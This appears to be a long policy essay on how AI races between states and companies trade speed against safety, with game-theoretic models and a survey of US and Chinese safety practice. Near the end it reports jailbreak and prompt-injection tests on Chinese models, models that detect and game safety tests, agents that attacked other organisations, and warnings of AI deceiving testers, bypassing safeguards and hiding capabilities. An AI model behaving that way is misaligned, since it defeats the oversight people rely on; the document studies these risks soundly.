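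Some newer nuclear states have found cheaper substitutes for advanced locks. Pakistan is widely thought to keep its warheads apart from its missiles in peacetime, which makes an accidental launch very difficult. In a crisis, though, it would have to assemble the weapons and disperse them, so it would lose this safeguard when the threat was greatest.

Waltz's point about small numbers does not apply well to AI weapons. A state with 20 warheads can put a trusted guard on each, but a drone's software can be copied at almost no cost, and an army short of soldiers will want to use as many copies as it can.

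### Why a threatened state may be careful

A country fighting for survival depends more than any other on weapons that work. If its interceptors are faulty, it may lose a city, while a peacetime army that bought them would only waste money. Horowitz argues more generally that militaries test their systems because they want them to work, and that weapons with large safety flaws by definition do not work well.

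He also doubts that many governments would let a machine decide on nuclear use. Leaders want to control whether a conflict escalates, and a system that acts without them takes that control away. Military commanders likewise prefer full control over their most destructive weapons. These motives could be strongest in a threatened state, since an unintended launch could start the war it fears.

Fear of losing control can also make automation more attractive. An autocrat may worry less about a faulty machine than about officers who refuse an order or join a coup. A pilot can turn an armed aircraft against the government, but a few loyalists at a central command post could run a fleet of drones. Horowitz therefore thinks autocracies might accept more risk from AI in their nuclear forces. Even a state with no foreign enemy could face this threat from its own officers.

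Armies are often slow to trust new weapons, even good ones. Horowitz writes that Union generals in the American Civil War preferred muzzle-loading rifles to faster breech-loading and repeating rifles, which were already mature. Their caution probably made their army less effective. In a more recent survey, soldiers who direct air strikes tended to prefer aircraft with a pilot on board to drones, even when the two had identical capabilities. Other soldiers dispute that this reflects what happens in practice.

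Distrust, however, may come only after a period of too much trust. Horowitz divides the adoption of a technology into three stages.

| Stage | Belief about the system | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | People think it is better than it is | Users follow it when it is wrong |
| Trust gap | People think it is worse than it is | Users ignore it when it is right |
| Calibration | Belief roughly matches performance | Remaining faults in the system |

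Automation bias can defeat safeguards that seem sound in theory. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence crews shot down two friendly aircraft. Horowitz and colleagues stress that people made the final decision to fire both times but trusted incorrect radar signals. Army investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question". In flight simulators, people with a very good but imperfect automatic aid made more mistakes than people without one. They missed problems the aid did not report and sometimes followed its advice even when it contradicted their training.

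Distrusting AI can also be dangerous. Faster detection of missile launches could give leaders more minutes to think, and better analysis could expose a false alarm. A country that refused such a tool out of general suspicion of AI might be more likely to launch by mistake. A state can therefore use AI in a dangerous setting without skipping safety, provided that people have tested the tool and know when to doubt it.

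A serious threat could lead an army to trust AI too much, or it could help the army learn how far to trust it. Commanders who desperately need a new system to work may convince themselves that it will. Horowitz reports research with Lauren Kahn in which people who knew only a little about AI were prone to overconfidence, so a state short of experts may trust a new system too much even if it has no wish to take risks. But a unit that launches drones every day in a war soon finds out whether they work, and may learn how far to trust them long before an army at peace does.

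Soldiers learn from combat only about events that happen often. No army has data on real nuclear attacks, so engineers must train a warning system on simulations, and its operators may go years without seeing it fail. Daily combat could make Ukraine's soldiers excellent judges of a drone's aim, but no one would learn from it how an automated warning system would behave in a nuclear crisis.

Horowitz thinks the worst case is AI that improves at a moderate pace, so that systems impress people enough to be used but still have serious faults. If the technology improves quickly, systems may become reliable before armies depend on them, and if it improves slowly, armies may decide not to use them. A threatened state could reach the point of using faulty systems sooner than a secure one, because it needs less encouragement to try something new.

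### Who suffers when a weapon fails

Much of the case for caution is that an unsafe weapon can harm its user. Suppose that an army would lose 5 units of military value by waiting for more tests, and that the tests would remove a 10 per cent chance of an accident that does 100 units of damage. If the army's own side would suffer all the damage, the tests spare that side 10 units on average, and the army should wait. If its side would suffer only a fifth of the damage, the tests spare it 2 units on average, and an army that ignores harm to others will skip them.

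| Example of an accident | Who suffers most | A threatened state's reason to prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| An air-defence crew shoots down a friendly aircraft | The user and its allies | Strong, because it needs the aircraft |
| A targeting system marks the wrong person | Civilians on the other side | Weak, unless allies or courts punish mistakes |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war | Both sides and their neighbours | Strong, unless defeat seems about as bad |

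After the Patriot accidents, the US Army began training crews on similar situations. It had lost trust and friendly aircraft, and it could study what had gone wrong. An army that mistakenly strikes an enemy town has less reason to investigate and may not learn that it made a mistake. Civilians near the front are therefore likely to bear more of the risk from rushed AI than the soldiers who use it.

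Allies can change this calculation. A threatened state that depends on foreign weapons may lose that supply if its own weapons kill too many civilians, which gives it a reason to avoid harming others. Ukraine relies heavily on European support, while Russia has no comparable donor that insists on careful targeting. Dependence on allies might therefore make a weaker state more cautious than a stronger one, but only if the allies find out about mistakes and are willing to act on them.

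A state that started a nuclear war by accident would suffer along with everyone else, so it has good reason to prevent such an accident as long as it has something to lose. A state that fears conquest has less to lose, so this reason is weaker, but it has just as much reason to avoid accidents that lose battles. Its army might test a missile's engine thoroughly, since a missile that fails to fly is useless, and still refuse a lock that could stop the missile from firing.

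## How one state's corner-cutting changes its rivals' choices

A laggard can make the leader less careful without deploying anything. To win, the leader has to stay ahead of whatever the laggard could build by rushing, so its lead limits how many precautions it can take. News of a rival's progress can change that limit, and a state that distrusts its rival may hurry just to stop the rival from finishing first.

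### How much safety a lead can buy

Armstrong and colleagues give each team a capability, c, and let it choose a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so choosing more safety lowers its score. The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. As before, a team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity.

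Suppose two teams know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can overtake it by choosing any level below s − Δ, though it may not want to.

1. If the laggard stays behind, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, so the laggard can expect s(1 − e).
2. If the laggard only just overtakes, its own AI succeeds with a probability of almost s − Δ, so it can expect about s − Δ.
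3. Overtaking is better when s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level of up to Δ/e, its lead divided by enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, it chooses 0.4, and the risk of disaster is 60 per cent. Either doubling the lead to 0.4 or halving enmity to 0.25 raises the safety level to 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20 per cent. Once the lead is as large as enmity, the leader can be completely safe.

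If the leader with the smaller lead chose a safety level of 0.6, the laggard could win with a level just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4 to the laggard, compared with 0.3 for letting the leader win, so the laggard would overtake and the world would get the more dangerous system.

The laggard never has to carry out this threat. Emery-Xu and colleagues, whose model includes this one as a special case, find that the laggard settles on a safety level of (1 − e)Δ/e, or 0.2 in the first example. Its score then equals the leader's, so the leader would lose if it took any more care. With no rival, the leader would choose complete safety, so all of the 60 per cent risk comes from the laggard's ability to skip the safety tax, even though only the leader's system is used.

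For the same reason, a minimum standard that binds the laggard also helps the leader. If the laggard could not go below a safety level of 0.5, the leader could choose almost 0.7 and still finish first. The risk would fall from 60 to about 30 per cent.

These results assume that the state with the higher score always wins and that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both states run dangerous tests, so that the loser's precautions matter too. Each state then takes less care, because its precautions partly benefit its rival if the rival wins. In the simplest version, with an enmity of 0.9, states choose a safety level up to 45 per cent lower when both states' precautions count equally than when only the winner's do.

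In a model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a state takes less care when its rival worries less about disasters. They suggest that autocracies may be such rivals, since research on war finds that democracies take more care to avoid casualties. A democracy would then take less care when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. Whether autocracies worry less about AI disasters is an open question, but the result requires only that one state worry less than the other, for whatever reason.

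In Fernández Domingos and Han's online race, players often answered a rival's Unsafe choice with one of their own, which is some evidence that people respond to rivals in this way.

### What rivals know about each other

States often hide their progress, which changes how much safety they choose. Armstrong and colleagues find that if each team knows only its own capability, c, it chooses a safety level of c / (e(n − 1) + 1), where n is the number of teams and e is the level of enmity between them. A more capable team chooses more safety because it will probably win anyway.

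If two teams have an enmity of 0.5, a leader with a capability of 0.9 that does not know its rival's capability chooses a safety level of 0.6, so the risk of disaster is 40 per cent. If both teams' capabilities then become public and the rival is at 0.85, the lead is only 0.05, so the leader's safety level drops to 0.1 and the risk rises to 90 per cent. If the rival is at 0.4, the lead is 0.5 and the leader can choose complete safety.

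The average effect of openness depends on how often races are close and how much the teams mind losing. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum.

| Maximum capability | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
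| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Teams take the least risk when they don't know their own capability, because they cannot tell whether cutting corners would help. States that have been building AI for years probably know their own capability, so the last two columns are more realistic. Neither of the cases they show is always safer than the other.

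Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, since the better research programme does not always finish first. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

e^(m × own k) / [e^(m × own k) + e^(m × rival's k)]

Here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.72, and m is decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage matters. A state ahead by 0.2 has a 50 per cent chance of winning when m is 0, 73 per cent when m is 5, and 88 per cent when m is 10. Cutting corners is most tempting when m is high, because a small gain in performance then greatly improves the odds of winning.

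High decisiveness is especially dangerous when two states know they are nearly level. In a race that Emery-Xu and colleagues simulated with an enmity of 0.9, openness was safer than secrecy when decisiveness (m) was below about 6 and more dangerous above that. They conclude that states should reveal their capabilities early in a race, when nobody knows which research will work, but that secrecy may be safer near the end.

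The atomic bomb project shows how a race can become more decisive. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in several countries were still publishing their results on nuclear fission. By 1942 the American and British governments had a much clearer idea of what a bomb required, and the United States spent heavily to build one. A government could struggle to tell when AI had reached the same point, so it might keep publishing for too long or become secretive too soon.

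The other historical examples in the paper fit the theory only loosely. In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, and the United States learned that a race it had treated as a low priority was close. It hurried its own programme, and a launch failed in December before another succeeded in January. The model predicts this kind of rush when states learn that they are nearly level.

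The missile race is a less convincing example. In the late 1950s the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1961 the Americans had learned that the Soviets had four such missiles to America's 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute the American build-up to the earlier overestimate. But the United States had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, so it built most of them after learning that it was ahead. A larger arsenal also doesn't show that engineers tested each missile less.

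### Finishing first so that a careless rival cannot

A cautious state may hurry because it expects its rival to be careless. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states that can each deploy a very powerful AI. Deployment costs I and brings a prize of V if the system is safe. If it is not, both states suffer damage of D. When the winner takes the whole prize, the gain from deploying first instead of letting the rival do so is

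p × V − I + D × (p − q)

where p is the chance that the state's own system is safe and q is the chance that its rival's is. Tan calls the last part, D × (p − q), the saviour premium.

Suppose that a state loses 10 by deploying its system, that each state would lose 200 in a disaster, and that the state thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's 60 per cent. The saviour premium is the 20-point difference multiplied by 200, which is 40. That is more than the state loses by deploying, so it would rather go first even if the prize were worthless. If each state would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the premium is 200. The states that fear a disaster most and trust their rivals least therefore have the most reason to hurry.

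Both sides may reason like this, although they can't both have the safer system. A state that rushes can also remove the advantage that is supposed to justify rushing. If it has to skip so much testing that its system becomes only 60 per cent likely to be safe, the premium disappears. A government making this argument needs to compare its rival's system with the one it would deploy in a hurry, which may be much worse than the one it could build with more time.

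When the two systems are equally safe, the size of the disaster doesn't affect whether a state prefers to deploy first or let its rival do so, because it suffers the same damage whoever causes it. Only the prize and the cost of deployment matter. With the same numbers and both systems 80 per cent safe, a state prefers to deploy first whenever the prize is worth more than 12.5. But it prefers deploying to a world in which nobody deploys only if the prize is worth more than 62.5.

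Tan calls the range between those two values the "suicide region", where each state deploys even though it would be better off if neither did. Raising the harm from a disaster from 200 to 1,000 moves the upper limit from 62.5 to 262.5 but doesn't change the lower one. In this model, a worse disaster therefore doesn't deter either state from deploying, and it widens the range in which both would be better off if neither did.

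That result assumes that the rival will certainly deploy if the state waits. Even a small chance that the rival would hold back restores much of the deterrent when the disaster is bad enough. If there were a 10 per cent chance that the rival would never deploy, for example, deploying would create a danger that might otherwise never have existed. The lower limit would then rise with the cost of a disaster, from 17.5 at a cost of 200 to 37.5 at 1,000 and 262.5 at 10,000.

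The size of the disaster also matters in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, because they measure enmity relative to it. If a disaster became twice as bad compared with victory, while defeat stayed the same, enmity would halve. A leader could then adopt twice as much safety, up to the maximum. Tan contrasts his result with a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which states can keep to safe development if the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of being first. That model covers the choice before a race begins, when a state can still hope that its rival will hold back.

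Tan also predicts that a limited AI disaster would not slow a race unless it led governments to change the rewards. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after their agents attacked other organisations, which is a partial counterexample. But both companies were in the same country and needed to repair their own systems. Two hostile governments might react in the opposite way, each deciding that the other's AI was too dangerous to be allowed to win.

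Reliable monitoring could reassure states while their rivals are still years from deployment. But Tan expects monitoring to cause a rush near the end, when a laggard can see that the leader is about to finish. Emery-Xu and colleagues similarly find that news of a close race is dangerous when a small advantage is enough to win.

### How much haste comes from the prize

Competitors in a race hurry both because they want to win and because others would bear part of the harm from any disaster they cause. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two causes for AI companies. In Gan's model, three identical companies choose how much of their computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A company that gets ahead is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a disaster at any company destroys the value of all three.

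The model covers the period from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Moving slowly leaves more time for safety research, so a company has to decide whether another month of delay is worth having. It accepts the month only if doing so lowers the total hazard, the sum of all the monthly risks, by at least

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × z

If three companies (N = 3) discount future income at 0.25 per cent a month (r), a month's head start helps by 0.075 (κ), and the prize is half the industry's value (z = 0.5), the delay has to lower the hazard by about 8.3 percentage points. Competition for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. If one rule set the same pace for all three companies, a reduction of 0.25 points would be enough.

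The table shows how the outcome changes when Gan removes each cause of haste.

| Situation | Computing power spent on capability | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 75% |
| They compete for the prize, but each counts the full risk its own research adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| They ignore part of the risk, but speed does not help to win the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace for all | 0.06% | 6% |

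The race takes 18 months, while the common rule extends the period to 69. Removing the prize for speed closes 91 per cent of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule if Gan does it first, but only 39 per cent if he first makes companies count the full risk, for an average of 65 per cent. The prize and the uncounted risk make each other worse, because a company that ignores two-thirds of the risk it creates will do more to win any given prize.

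These numbers describe a scenario, not a forecast. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the racing companies faced a 25 per cent risk instead, the prize would account for only 44 per cent of the gap on average. Gan set κ so that the companies would spend exactly half their computing power on capability, which largely fixes the prize's share of the 8.3 points in advance. The model also assumes that each company divides its computing power the same way throughout and cannot choose to do more safety research.

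One company can do little to reduce the risk by itself. If it slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their capability research from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power, and the risk falls from 75 to 57 per cent. That is about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve if all three companies followed it.

Rivals may also respond to restraint by speeding up. Gan finds that when one of N evenly matched companies slows down slightly, the others slow down too only if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value each company keeps whoever wins. If the prize is smaller than that, they speed up. With two companies, N(N − 2) is zero, so a small change in one company's speed always pushes the other in the same direction. With four, this happens only if the prize is more than eight times the value each company keeps. If states behave like these companies, corner-cutting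 should spread more predictably between two evenly matched powers than among several.

Sharing discoveries has a different effect from revealing one's progress. If every company published its findings immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear the full risk that its research added, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. But Gan doesn't consider that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. A state that shared everything would lose its lead and could no longer use it to improve safety.

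### Spending a lead on safety

If a longer lead leaves more room for safety work, a careful leader might try to get further ahead and then slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, calls on companies to improve their models more slowly, though not to stop training, so that work on preventing risks can keep up. Amodei believes that "even an extra year or two" before models become critically capable could greatly reduce the danger if developers used the time for alignment (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

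He proposes three steps. AI companies would give outside evaluators permanent access similar to what employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Amodei accepts that the democracies' lead over China limits how far they can slow down by themselves. He therefore also supports keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, protecting models from theft, and stopping rivals from training their own models on the answers of American ones. Anthropic has similarly argued that democracies already have a large lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

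The lead may be too short for this plan. Scott Alexander put the American advantage at one to two years, so slowing down by "a year or two" would use up all of it. If the lead were 12 months and the government insisted on staying at least three months ahead, developers would have nine months for extra safety work. Chip controls that added six months to the lead would give developers 15 months, but if a spy stole a model and cut the lead to three months, they would have none. Governments have only rough estimates of the lead, and the missile race shows that they can be wrong even about who is ahead.

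Companies decide how fast to develop AI, and the leading American company may be only slightly ahead of the next one. If so, it cannot use the country's whole lead over foreign rivals to slow down for safety unless other American companies slow down too. This is why Amodei wants companies to coordinate, though he says some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support.

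*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), these include a speed limit to stop AI from taking over its own improvement completely. An American law could hold back every American company at once, which would address the problem Gan describes, but it would not bind Chinese companies.

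A leader might also keep its lead instead of using it to make its AI safer. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, winning by a wide margin is worth no more than winning narrowly, so the leader has no other use for its lead. A real state can use a longer lead to earn more, build better weapons or put pressure on its rivals. Kumari reports that President Donald Trump opposes slowing down because the United States must stay ahead of China, and quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a government believes this, chip controls would lengthen its lead without making its AI any safer.

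The advice could even backfire if the laggard is hostile enough to gamble when it falls far behind, as in Stafford and colleagues' model. Armstrong and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the laggard's system matters only if it outscores the leader's. Their assumption fits a race to build one all-powerful AI better than an arms race, where a state can still cause a catastrophe with an inferior system.

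### Whether a rival would let the leader finish

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the usual reasons for racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, are also reasons not to race. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know this. But a rival that expected to be at the leading state's mercy would have good reason to attack before that state finished. A system strong enough to defeat a great power might also be too strong for its makers to control, and it could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

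In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects to Amodei on similar grounds. He agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues. But he asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should expect to control an AI powerful enough to make industry, energy and alliances irrelevant.

This is a serious problem for a state that wants the largest possible lead, but less so for one that wants to stay modestly ahead. An AI could be useful enough that coming second would hurt, but not so powerful that the loser would start a war rather than accept second place. A state may also race mainly because it fears a rival's AI. That fear can be reasonable even though building superintelligence is dangerous, because the rival might build it anyway.

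Much therefore depends on whether a state would still race if it knew its rival would hold back. In a prisoner's dilemma it would, because racing is better for it whatever the rival does. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence instead creates a trust dilemma, in which each state would prefer joint restraint but races because it fears the other will.

Suppose each state values the outcome at 0.8 if both hold back, 0.6 if it races alone, 0.4 if both race, and 0.2 if it holds back while its rival races. A state then does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more than 50 per cent likely to do the same. If it valued racing alone at 0.9 instead, it would do better by racing even if it were certain its rival would hold back.

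Tan's suicide region is a trust dilemma in which each state expects the other to deploy. Both would prefer that nobody deployed, so they need a reason to believe the other will hold back, and a verified agreement might give them one. Outside that region, when the prize is large enough to justify the risk, trust alone would not stop them from deploying.

A laggard may also try to sabotage the leader. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction. If one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres. Losing sides often did something similar in Gruetzemacher and colleagues' simulation games.

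Sabotage limits how useful a long lead can be. In the earlier example, where enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.4 and a lead of 0.4 gives 0.8. Suppose that only the longer lead provokes an attack, and that a successful attack cuts that lead to 0.1 and the safety level to 0.2. The longer lead is still safer on average unless the attack is more than two-thirds likely to succeed. If every successful attack also started a war as bad as an AI disaster, the longer lead would be worse once the chance of success passed one half.

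The threat of sabotage could also make the leader more careful. If it expects a rival to attack whenever it rushes towards dominance, it has less to gain from skipping safety work. This works only if the rival can spot the project in time, damage it, and tell whether the leader is slowing down or about to win. Telling the difference may be hard, because a data centre running safety tests may look much like one training an AI weapon.

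A leader that wanted to reassure its rivals would therefore have to show them how it was using its lead. But if they saw that it had slowed down, they would also learn that they might be able to catch up. If they were close behind and a small advantage would decide the race, this could start the rush the leader had slowed down to avoid.

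## What China and the United States have done so far

China is behind the United States in AI, and its developers have published fewer safety tests and built weaker protection against misuse. This is what we would expect if less capable states are less willing to accept the safety tax. But Chinese companies added safeguards in late 2026 while they were still behind, and the American government has put speed before caution even though the United States is ahead.

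### How far behind China is

In mid-2026 the best open-weight Chinese model was roughly four to six months behind the American frontier, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The assessment came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the American government. GLM-5.2, released on 16 June by the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at the time. CAISI found it similar in overall ability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

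The size of the gap depends heavily on the test. The table gives some of CAISI's scores out of 100.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building attacks from known software flaws (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
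| High-school competition mathematics (SMT 2025) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

All four models score above 90 in science and mathematics, so those tests can no longer separate them. The American lead is large in hacking and on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and keeps private so developers cannot train on it. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, but on CAISI's software test it did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

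Neo Research, a testing lab in Singapore, put DeepSeek's V4 Pro three to six months behind Mythos in hacking, according to TNW's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 then beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws but trailed both at exploiting them. Z.ai chose which models to compare on the second test. 智东西's *腾讯Hy4开眼了* (2026) reports that Tencent acknowledged in November that its new model, Hy4, still trailed the top closed models by a wide margin, especially on Tencent's own hardest tests.

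Estimates in months of the gap between American and Chinese models compare release dates, so the real gap is wider if American companies hold finished models back for longer than Chinese companies do. Even so, half a year is much less than the one to two years Scott Alexander assumed in 2025. China is close enough to believe it could catch up, which is one of the conditions for a laggard to gamble in Stafford and colleagues' model.

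### Published safety tests

Thorbecke (2026), a Bloomberg columnist, wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* that developers published a safety report with only 3.6 per cent of 857 model releases. The figure comes from SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, which counted something slightly different.

SemiAnalysis looked at models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found 31 releases with a published safety result for that specific model, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. A single result on harmful answers or privacy was enough for a release to count, even if it came out after launch. Only nine releases, or 1.1 per cent, had a result by launch day, and the researchers found no safety disclosure at all for 813.

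The count was strict in other ways. Arab48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026) explains that the count included 116 research models as well as 741 made for products, and that results for a main model did not carry over to its other versions. A company that tested its best model thoroughly and released it in eight sizes would therefore score one out of eight. General statements did not count either. DeepSeek says that it evaluates its models and attacks them to find weaknesses, but this doesn't show how any particular model performed.

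SemiAnalysis warned against ranking companies by these percentages and pointed out that a company may run tests without publishing them. It gave no comparable figure for American companies, but theirs would probably be low too if the count included every small or experimental model since 2021. Many of the 857 models may have been too weak to need much testing.

Comparing only the most advanced models is more informative. By mid-September, no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three main dangers: hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published safety reports for some of their major launches. The difference in disclosure therefore looks real, though 3.6 per cent is a poor measure of it.

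The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* applies the same criteria to companies from several countries. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, and OpenAI came first in risk assessment. Three companies failed: DeepSeek (China), xAI (United States), and Mistral (France). Mistral came last even though the European Union is a leader in regulating AI safety.

Nationality explains these grades poorly. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) put xAI and Meta in the same tier as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba, well below the top three. By the summer of 2026, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth place and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh, although both work under the same government and can buy the same chips.

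The grades seem to follow a company's position in AI more closely. Anthropic and OpenAI build some of the strongest models and got the best grades, while the three companies that failed are all behind them. This fits the argument about laggards if we apply it to companies instead of states. But the leaders also have more money and staff, and the grades depend partly on what companies publish.

### Tests of Chinese safeguards

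Anyone can test an open-weight model without asking its developer. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests for help with hacking, each with an obviously malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards). But when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks over many steps, without mentioning a malicious purpose, it refused none of them.

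GLM-5.2 also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models did, but it was more careful than the other Chinese models in the test.

CAISI also hid malicious instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to test whether they could hijack the model while it worked as an agent. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. CAISI then used an automated system to design attacks tailored to each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as the closed American ones.

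The American models had an advantage in these comparisons because CAISI tested them as the public gets them, with their filters on. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service. The results are good evidence about what a criminal could get from each model, because a criminal can also download GLM-5.2 and even train it to stop refusing. They are weaker evidence about how much effort Z.ai put into safety.

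Missing filters can't explain all the weaknesses of Chinese models. For *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?*, researchers from the China Media Project tested DeepSeek-R1 on the company's own website, where its filters were presumably running, and easily got accurate instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives. Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max gave similar answers when they tried a trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier. OpenAI closed the researchers' accounts after they tried just one of the prompts on its service. This was an informal test of older models, and GLM-5.2 seems harder to jailbreak than other Chinese models that CAISI has tested.

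Researchers in China have also found problems. Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, monitors models from 15 developers around the world for hacking, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*. In May 2026, its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving in frontier models, while safety against loss of control was stagnating. The newsletter also describes tests by a major think tank linked to the Chinese state, which found that most coding models lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

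Any of these tests may make a model look safer than it is. Neo Research found early signs that Chinese models can recognise when they are being tested, according to the South China Morning Post's *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*. American models do this too. A model that behaves better in tests than in ordinary use would mislead its developer as well as outsiders.

### What the law requires

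The Chinese government requires more of developers before a public release than the American government does. Since 2023, companies in China have had to file public-facing models with regulators before launch (Qian, *China's AI Landscape*). Most new models must also pass a series of tests (Chan 2026, *China is scared of AI*). These rules suggest that China does not put speed above all else, even though it is behind.

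However, Chan says these rules mostly address political and social risks. Officials do not want chatbots to give forbidden answers about Taiwan, harm children or help start a mass movement. A model could comply with the rules and still help someone attack a power station.

The registry also leaves out a lot. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records and found that each usually covers a family of models, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share one entry and regulators rarely see updates. The registry doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, so it would do little to prevent an accident like OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test environment.

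China's national safety standard for generative AI contains more detailed requirements. CSET, an American research centre, doubts that China can enforce the stricter ones. In the introduction to *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence*, its English translation of the standard, it cites fierce competition and the speed at which Chinese companies release new models. If CSET is right, competition inside China may weaken safety regardless of how the country compares with the United States.

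On 14 September 2026 China published version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. The national committee for cybersecurity standards wrote it under the supervision of the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. The framework updates a September 2025 version, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) described as a comprehensive account of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand AI risks. The new version warns that models might take permissions or resources without authorisation, bypass safeguards, deceive the people testing them and hide what they can do. It also warns that faults in agents that can run programs and reach networks could cause real damage if the agents are poorly monitored or poorly isolated.

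American developers worry about much the same dangers, but the framework is not a binding law. According to SemiAnalysis, it creates no mandatory duties that depend on how capable a model is. A Chinese company can therefore build a far more dangerous model without any new obligation to test it. Chinese officials have announced plans for a law covering the whole life cycle of AI, which could change this.

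China also has less public capacity to test frontier models. It set up the China AI Safety and Development Association in February 2025 as its counterpart to the British and American safety institutes. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that the association mainly represented China abroad and did not seem designed to test models. The think tank CAICT does run safety evaluations, and ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invites companies to register for them.

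In the United States, the main binding duties on AI developers come from state law. California's SB 53 addresses catastrophic risks, which China's registration rules mostly don't cover. CAISI can test models for the federal government, but Congress has not required such tests before release. China therefore has stricter rules overall, but California more strictly regulates the dangers that matter most to the argument about shared risk.

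### New safeguards at Chinese companies

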